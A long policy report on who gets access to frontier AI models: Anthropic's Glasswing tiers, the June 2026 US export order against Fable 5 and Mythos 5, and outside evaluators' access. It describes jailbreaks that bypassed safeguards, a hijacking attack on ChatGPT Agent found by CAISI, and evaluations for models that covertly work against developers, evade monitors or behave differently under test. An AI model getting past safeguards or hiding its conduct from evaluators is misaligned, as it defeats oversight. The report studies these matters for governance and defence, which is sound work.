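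Anthropic compared the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%, practically the same as the 67.6% it achieved with no safeguards.

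The classifiers offered no protection on this test once a client had Red Team Access, so the outcome depends on the vetting and on what Anthropic does with its logs. Some blocks remain in that tier, for instance on deploying ransomware. Defense Access leaves a smaller gap in protection. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure is probably lower, since the four successes may all have come on the easiest challenges, and nine blocked attacks from a named client ought to attract attention.

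On 30 November Anthropic extended the programme to US public bodies on Amazon's GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for government work. Administrators apply on behalf of their security teams, and approved customers can use Mythos 5.2 there on material covered by US export rules for defence technology (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). The announcement cites the contractor Booz Allen, which had earlier used Mythos Preview. One of its analysts reviewed eight systems in twelve days, which Booz Allen says would normally take a larger team several months.

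### The case for and against invitation

Access by invitation is quick because Anthropic didn't have to build an application process before the first repairs began. Some partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. A small group of clients is also easier to monitor, and a provider can choose those whose work protects the most people.

The software developer Willison (2026) supports the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The argument for a head start depends on how soon other companies catch up. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber five months later, though it restricted that model too.

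Sceptics saw the restricted access as a sales technique. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was research chief at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and pointed to the premium price of a scarce product. The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI feared possible misuse in 2019, whereas outside firms have confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The price has also fallen. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may still have welcomed the publicity as a side effect.

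The more serious complaint is that Anthropic favoured large firms. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were named partners, and all four had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got a powerful tool months before their smaller competitors could ask for it. Each choice has a good defence, since a flaw in Windows or a major cloud affects far more people than one in a small firm's product. But Anthropic didn't publish a full list of the organisations it had admitted, and those it hadn't chosen received no decision they could challenge. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it passed over a small company with equally important software.

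Access by invitation also doesn't scale. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number. Some small teams had another route from the start, because open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, and the October tiers let many more request access. Researchers who work alone still can't get Red Team Access, just as they can't apply for Daybreak Red.

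## The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself, but in June 2026 the US government took over deciding who could use the company's newest models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

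| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts off both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

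### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

Trump's executive order set up a voluntary process for the government to examine new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and work with the government to select those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government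 access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

None of this existed yet when Anthropic released the two models a week later. Before the launch, Anthropic had let testers, including some from the US and UK governments, try to break Fable's safeguards. After the launch, the administration learned of a way to bypass one of those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

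Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company about 90 minutes to comply. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said the letter contained no details of the security concern. Gizmodo reported that Lutnick had not mentioned cybersecurity.

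### Nationality as an access attribute

Lutnick's rule was a simple form of attribute-based access control that barred foreign persons from using the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export regulations treat people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies as foreign if they are incorporated outside the US. A French engineer in Boston could therefore use Fable if she had a green card but not if she was on a work visa, and an American could use it from Paris.

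Anthropic's ordinary checks on location and payment could not tell these people apart from other users. Its 2025 ownership rule concerns a company's shareholders, not its staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider that cannot check the attribute a rule depends on can only admit everyone or refuse everyone, and the order made admitting everyone illegal.

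To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to:

1. Collect proof of citizenship or permanent residence from every individual user. A driving licence usually isn't enough, and many Americans have no passport.
2. Get every business customer to sort its own staff and contractors. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which foreign employees could reach the models, directly or indirectly, and to keep records of when access stopped.
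3. Find out who is behind requests that come from software, such as a sales tool or coding agent that serves many people through one API key.
4. Separate its own employees by nationality. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Checking users' eligibility would probably have taken weeks, and users would have lost some privacy. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million eligible people had gone through a check that wrongly rejects 5%, the rate assumed earlier for Daybreak, five million of them would have lost access. Anthropic or a contractor would have held identity documents for the rest, which thieves would want.

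Two weeks later the government made the rule enforceable by basing access on employer instead of nationality. According to The Indian Express, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Many of the organisations belonged to Glasswing, so Anthropic already knew them. The change suggests that nationality had been a poor measure of risk. Foreign engineers at an approved bank, for example, could use Mythos 5 again, but Glasswing partners missing from the list still had no access, even for their American staff.

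The order also named two models instead of a capability. It didn't name Mythos Preview, the model Glasswing began with, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed to Bloomberg that they could still use it, according to Outlook Business. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been about to join Glasswing, learned after the order that it would not get access. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which Glasswing members kept access.

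### The flaw behind the order

The evidence came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed a safeguard, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

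Anthropic then tested at least eight other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

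Together this is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. The same technique, pushed further, could still have drawn more dangerous answers from a model that shares its abilities with Mythos 5, though Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such ability. The government's view is harder to assess because it gave no public reasons for the order at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

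Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often.

Requests blocked on Fable go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test. The new classifier therefore probably did very little to hinder attackers, while programmers more often got a weaker model for ordinary work.

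### A severity scale for safeguard failures

The two sides also had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, meaning a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it mostly unlocks requests that are probably harmless but that Fable's classifiers block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered the Amazon technique minor and said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

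With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale. The June proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
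| Discoverability | Requires specialist knowledge | Widely known and available online |

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain. It might score high on ease, because Anthropic described the technique as little more than an ordinary programming request. The June proposal had no rule for combining the four scores, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

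Capability gain also depends on what competitors have released. A jailbreak that looks serious in June may look trivial by September if another company has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The 2025 export rule on weights had an exemption based on similar reasoning, which covered closed models less capable than the best open one.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promises to give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promises to give prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, to provide staff and computing power for joint research,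 and to work on a voluntary industry standard.

Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers whose services stopped for 18 days had no say in the terms.

Anthropic still could not choose its clients freely after the controls ended. Fable 5 returned for users everywhere on 1 July, but on the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5.

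### GPT-5.6 Sol's approved customers

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process, without an export order. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers at the administration's request. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the administration had approved them, while The Indian Express described them as vetted partners whose details OpenAI had shared with the authorities. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official said it did not provide approvals for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to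 frontier AI models*, 2026).

A column by the law firm Steptoe pointed out that the list was not public and that there was no way to apply. A security company outside the list could not learn the criteria or find out whether anyone had considered it. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

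### Whether the law allowed the order

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Such letters can also be issued quickly. Kessler said the letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

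Lutnick's choice of legal provisions raised doubts. One provision covers military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is also unclear whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country also exclude compiled programs, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct their source code. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that it would be a "considerable stretch"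 to treat a model's answer as a release.

Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can use the answers for distillation, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, so it is a weak reason to cut off a user who sends only a few.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal basis plausible. He argued that model weights fit the export rules best, but that controlling them would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department could also claim that certain answers are controlled information about how to build hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. He added that the House had passed a bill in January to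 bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

According to both analyses, the order's legal basis was weakest for ordinary users, who were most of the people it affected. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to question what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

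### The case for state control, and the objections

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should have this power when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

There are good reasons for such an order. A developer that judges its own safeguards also earns money from keeping the model on sale. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. If criminals used a model to attack a power grid, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. The government may also know things about attackers that a company cannot. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's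 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The June order also showed how quickly a government can get a hosted model withdrawn, since Anthropic stopped serving both models worldwide within hours. In a real emergency, such as a universal jailbreak that criminals are already using, a slow legal process could allow serious harm.

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard of proof. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if one such finding were enough to recall a model. This argument is persuasive up to a point, because no developer claims to have perfect safeguards. A workable rule would have to be based on how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, which the severity scale is meant to measure.

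Others suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. The evidence doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's delay two weeks later shows that the administration was worried about more than one company, but only Anthropic received a legal order.

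John Coleman of the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression complained in The Indian Express that nobody knew how the government had chosen the organisations on the Mythos 5 list or why it had left others out. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

Stamos said that if the administration wanted to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". The British security institute RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that once allies have seen the United States cut off a model overnight, they have more reason to build their own or adopt open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

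RUSI's commentary also applies the principle of least privilege to the government's own access under the executive order. The questions are whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period that proved negotiable, whether the access covers only the ability under review, and whether anyone can revoke it. A developer would ask the same of any other client seeking elevated access. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under published legal powers, whereas the US threshold is classified.

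### Rules and practice up to December 2026

The administration completed its voluntary framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A firm that wants early access to a covered model therefore has no public criteria to meet.

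The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports that reading. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. The government has since gained a regular role in some decisions about individual clients, because it and Anthropic now jointly review applicants for the company's highest security tier.

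On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. None of the reported terms covers how the companies or the government choose clients.

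Commerce issued new export controls in November, but they cover a different resource. They apply to advanced chips and remote access to large amounts of computing power, including data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

Several bills in Congress would make review compulsory. One of them, the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The June order had no end date, so Anthropic had no such protection.

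None of these proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats, who won both houses in the midterm elections, were reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and more reporting of safety incidents.

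## Outside evaluators and the depth of their access

The bills before Congress would give a government agency the right to examine models before release, but most outside testing so far has depended on voluntary agreements with developers. The testers include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States. They also include private groups, such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do and what risks they pose, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers.

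Evaluators often need more access than a customer gets. If a customer's request for help with a cyberattack is refused, the model may lack the necessary knowledge, it may have been trained to decline, or a safeguard classifier may have blocked its answer. An evaluator has to find out which explanation is right, because attackers can sometimes get around a refusal or a classifier but can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

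### How far an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. It describes three depths of model access.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this helps to find | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
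| Black-box | Ask questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and sometimes without classifiers or refusal training | Dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards | Misuse of a model that doesn't refuse; few technical secrets |
| Grey-box | Also see word probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model on new examples | Abilities that refusals or poor prompts hide | Details of the model's design, and methods for defeating its safeguards |
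| White-box | See and change all internal activity, and control how fine-tuning works | Hidden behaviour that questions alone miss | Enough detail to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

Word probabilities show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but customers who ask a million times will get it about 100 times. An evaluator with access to the word probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

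Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. If a model carries out a dangerous task after a little fine-tuning, its refusals were probably hiding the ability. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, may contain signs of deception that don't appear in its answers.

An evaluator can do most of this without receiving a copy of the weights. The developer can run the evaluator's tools on its own servers and return the results, or invite the evaluator to its offices.

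Test results can mislead evaluators who have no other information about the model. A company might report only results with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Evaluators can check for this if they see the company's full test reports. They can also design better tests if they know what the training data contained, but a competitor could use the same details to copy the company's methods.

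Evaluators who have access for only a week or so can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. AISI and Apollo had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### The Oxford proposal for a research API

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access and information, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). In a 2023 Oxford study based on published research and interviews, Bucknall and Trager sort access by what researchers want to do with a model, such as sampling answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it or modifying it.

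Their proposed research API would offer such functions without releasing the model. Separate permissions for each function would suit researchers' varied needs better than ranked access levels. A researcher who studies activations may never need to fine-tune a model, but could receive both permissions at AL2. Levels are still useful as shorthand in contracts and regulation, as long as developers don't treat them as fixed packages.

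### One request in RUSI's matrix

RUSI has studied the damage that access for evaluators could do. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff. Google supported the project. The report identifies seven security risks:

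- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights or distils the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
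- **Credential compromise:** a thief uses an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the evaluation ends.

The report treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of these risks. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates each risk for different kinds of access. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means that the access helps considerably, and "low" means that it contributes little or only indirectly.

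Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether safety training removed a new model's ability to write malware or only taught it to refuse. The evaluator asks to fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of compliant answers and then query it for four weeks. This request falls under two rows of the matrix, one for querying a model and one for changing its internals.

| Risk | Querying | Changing internals | A control from the report |
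|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium | An environment that blocks exports |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | No rating | An interface limited to the task |
| Model manipulation | No rating | High | None listed under this heading |
| Jailbreak | High | High | Sandboxed fine-tuning |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High | Vetting of the evaluator |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium | Security training |
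| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Physical security keys |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | Credentials that expire automatically |

The developer could reasonably let the evaluator fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the developer's own servers, and delete the copy after four weeks. Manipulation would then matter much less than its rating suggests, because nobody else would use the altered copy. Weaponisation would remain the main danger, since the evaluator's staff, or a thief with their login, could use a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Vetting, physical keys and logs address that danger better than forbidding fine-tuning, which would leave the evaluator's question unanswered.

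Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with context. When considering the "high" rating for jailbreaks through querying, a developer should compare the evaluator with its other clients. If the developer is about to sell access to the model to millions of people, one more party with an ordinary account adds little risk.

The matrix has no column for the harm that follows when an evaluator gets too little access and misses a danger. A developer that used only the matrix would nearly always find a reason to grant less access, although the report argues for meaningful outside testing.

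### What evaluators received before autumn 2026

In November 2024, the US and UK government institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety*. AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025.

In 2025 CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI studied how the product was built and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found. CAISI first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled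 the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. If CAISI had been forced to stop after its first analysis, it would have reported the vulnerabilities as harmless. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

OpenAI gave AISI deeper access for testing safeguards against biological misuse. AISI received unreleased versions of models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two organizations met weekly, and AISI produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

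Private evaluators' access varied. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) as well as final release candidates. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, but METR couldn't check this without seeing those results.

METR got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

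### Evaluators inside the companies

These tests mostly examined a model, but some risks depend on how a company develops and supervises it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors every use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

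On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

The first outside evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. METR's access is unusually broad, but it doesn't meet RUSI's definition of AL3, which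 requires access to the architecture.

Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, including METR | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic initially wanted stricter terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

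OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training. Goodfire will study models' internals, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

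Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

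Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can also restrict Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons.

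Under the principle of least privilege, each evaluator gets only the access its task needs. This works well for a penetration tester whose task is known in advance, but less well for someone looking for problems the developer has overlooked, because neither side can know beforehand which records will matter. The developer could let evaluators request more access as they work and publish its reasons for any refusal.

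### Access by law

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers of access under the EU's AI Act, as RUSI points out. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

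METR and Apollo could use the powers in these articles only if the Commission appointed them as experts. Article 92 is meant for checking compliance when documents aren't enough, or for investigating systemic risks, so it suits a formal inquiry better than weekly exchanges like those between OpenAI and AISI. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. They may well speak more freely to an evaluator that can't fine them.

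The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, calls for independent evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Appropriate access may follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a step change in ability. This is their interpretation, and a developer could still argue that black-box access was appropriate for its newest model.

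The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had a week, about a quarter of that. The voluntary US process set up in June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days.

A legal right of access would work best as a minimum. The developer couldn't withdraw it after an unwelcome report, and voluntary agreements could add the informal contact with staff that a formal demand is unlikely to produce.

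### Theft, secrecy and cost

Developers worry that evaluators could leak their models or secrets. If each of six evaluators had a 0.5% chance of leaking what they saw, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3%. The 0.5% is the rate assumed earlier for people who received Llama's weights. A large developer already runs this risk with thousands of employees. Most of the incidents in RUSI's report involve customers, contractors, employees or criminals. The closest case to a leak by an evaluator is the first LLaMA model, whose weights leaked after Meta sent them to approved researchers. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the weights on their own servers, but the risk of a leak is a weak reason to refuse deeper tests there.

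Secrecy is harder to protect because evaluators still know what they learned after their accounts are closed. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could unintentionally carry know-how from one to the other. Separate teams and contract terms reduce this risk. But information that a company regards as a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. Letting evaluators disclose that they had to leave something out is a sensible compromise, although readers still can't judge how important the missing information was.

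Evaluations also take up staff time, and a month of testing can delay a release. If the developer changes the model during that month, the results no longer describe the version it sells. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and one liaison for each evaluation. Embedded evaluators can avoid some of the delay by testing during development.

### Dependence and fear of losing access

Evaluators depend on the companies they judge. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant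 business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, whose own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

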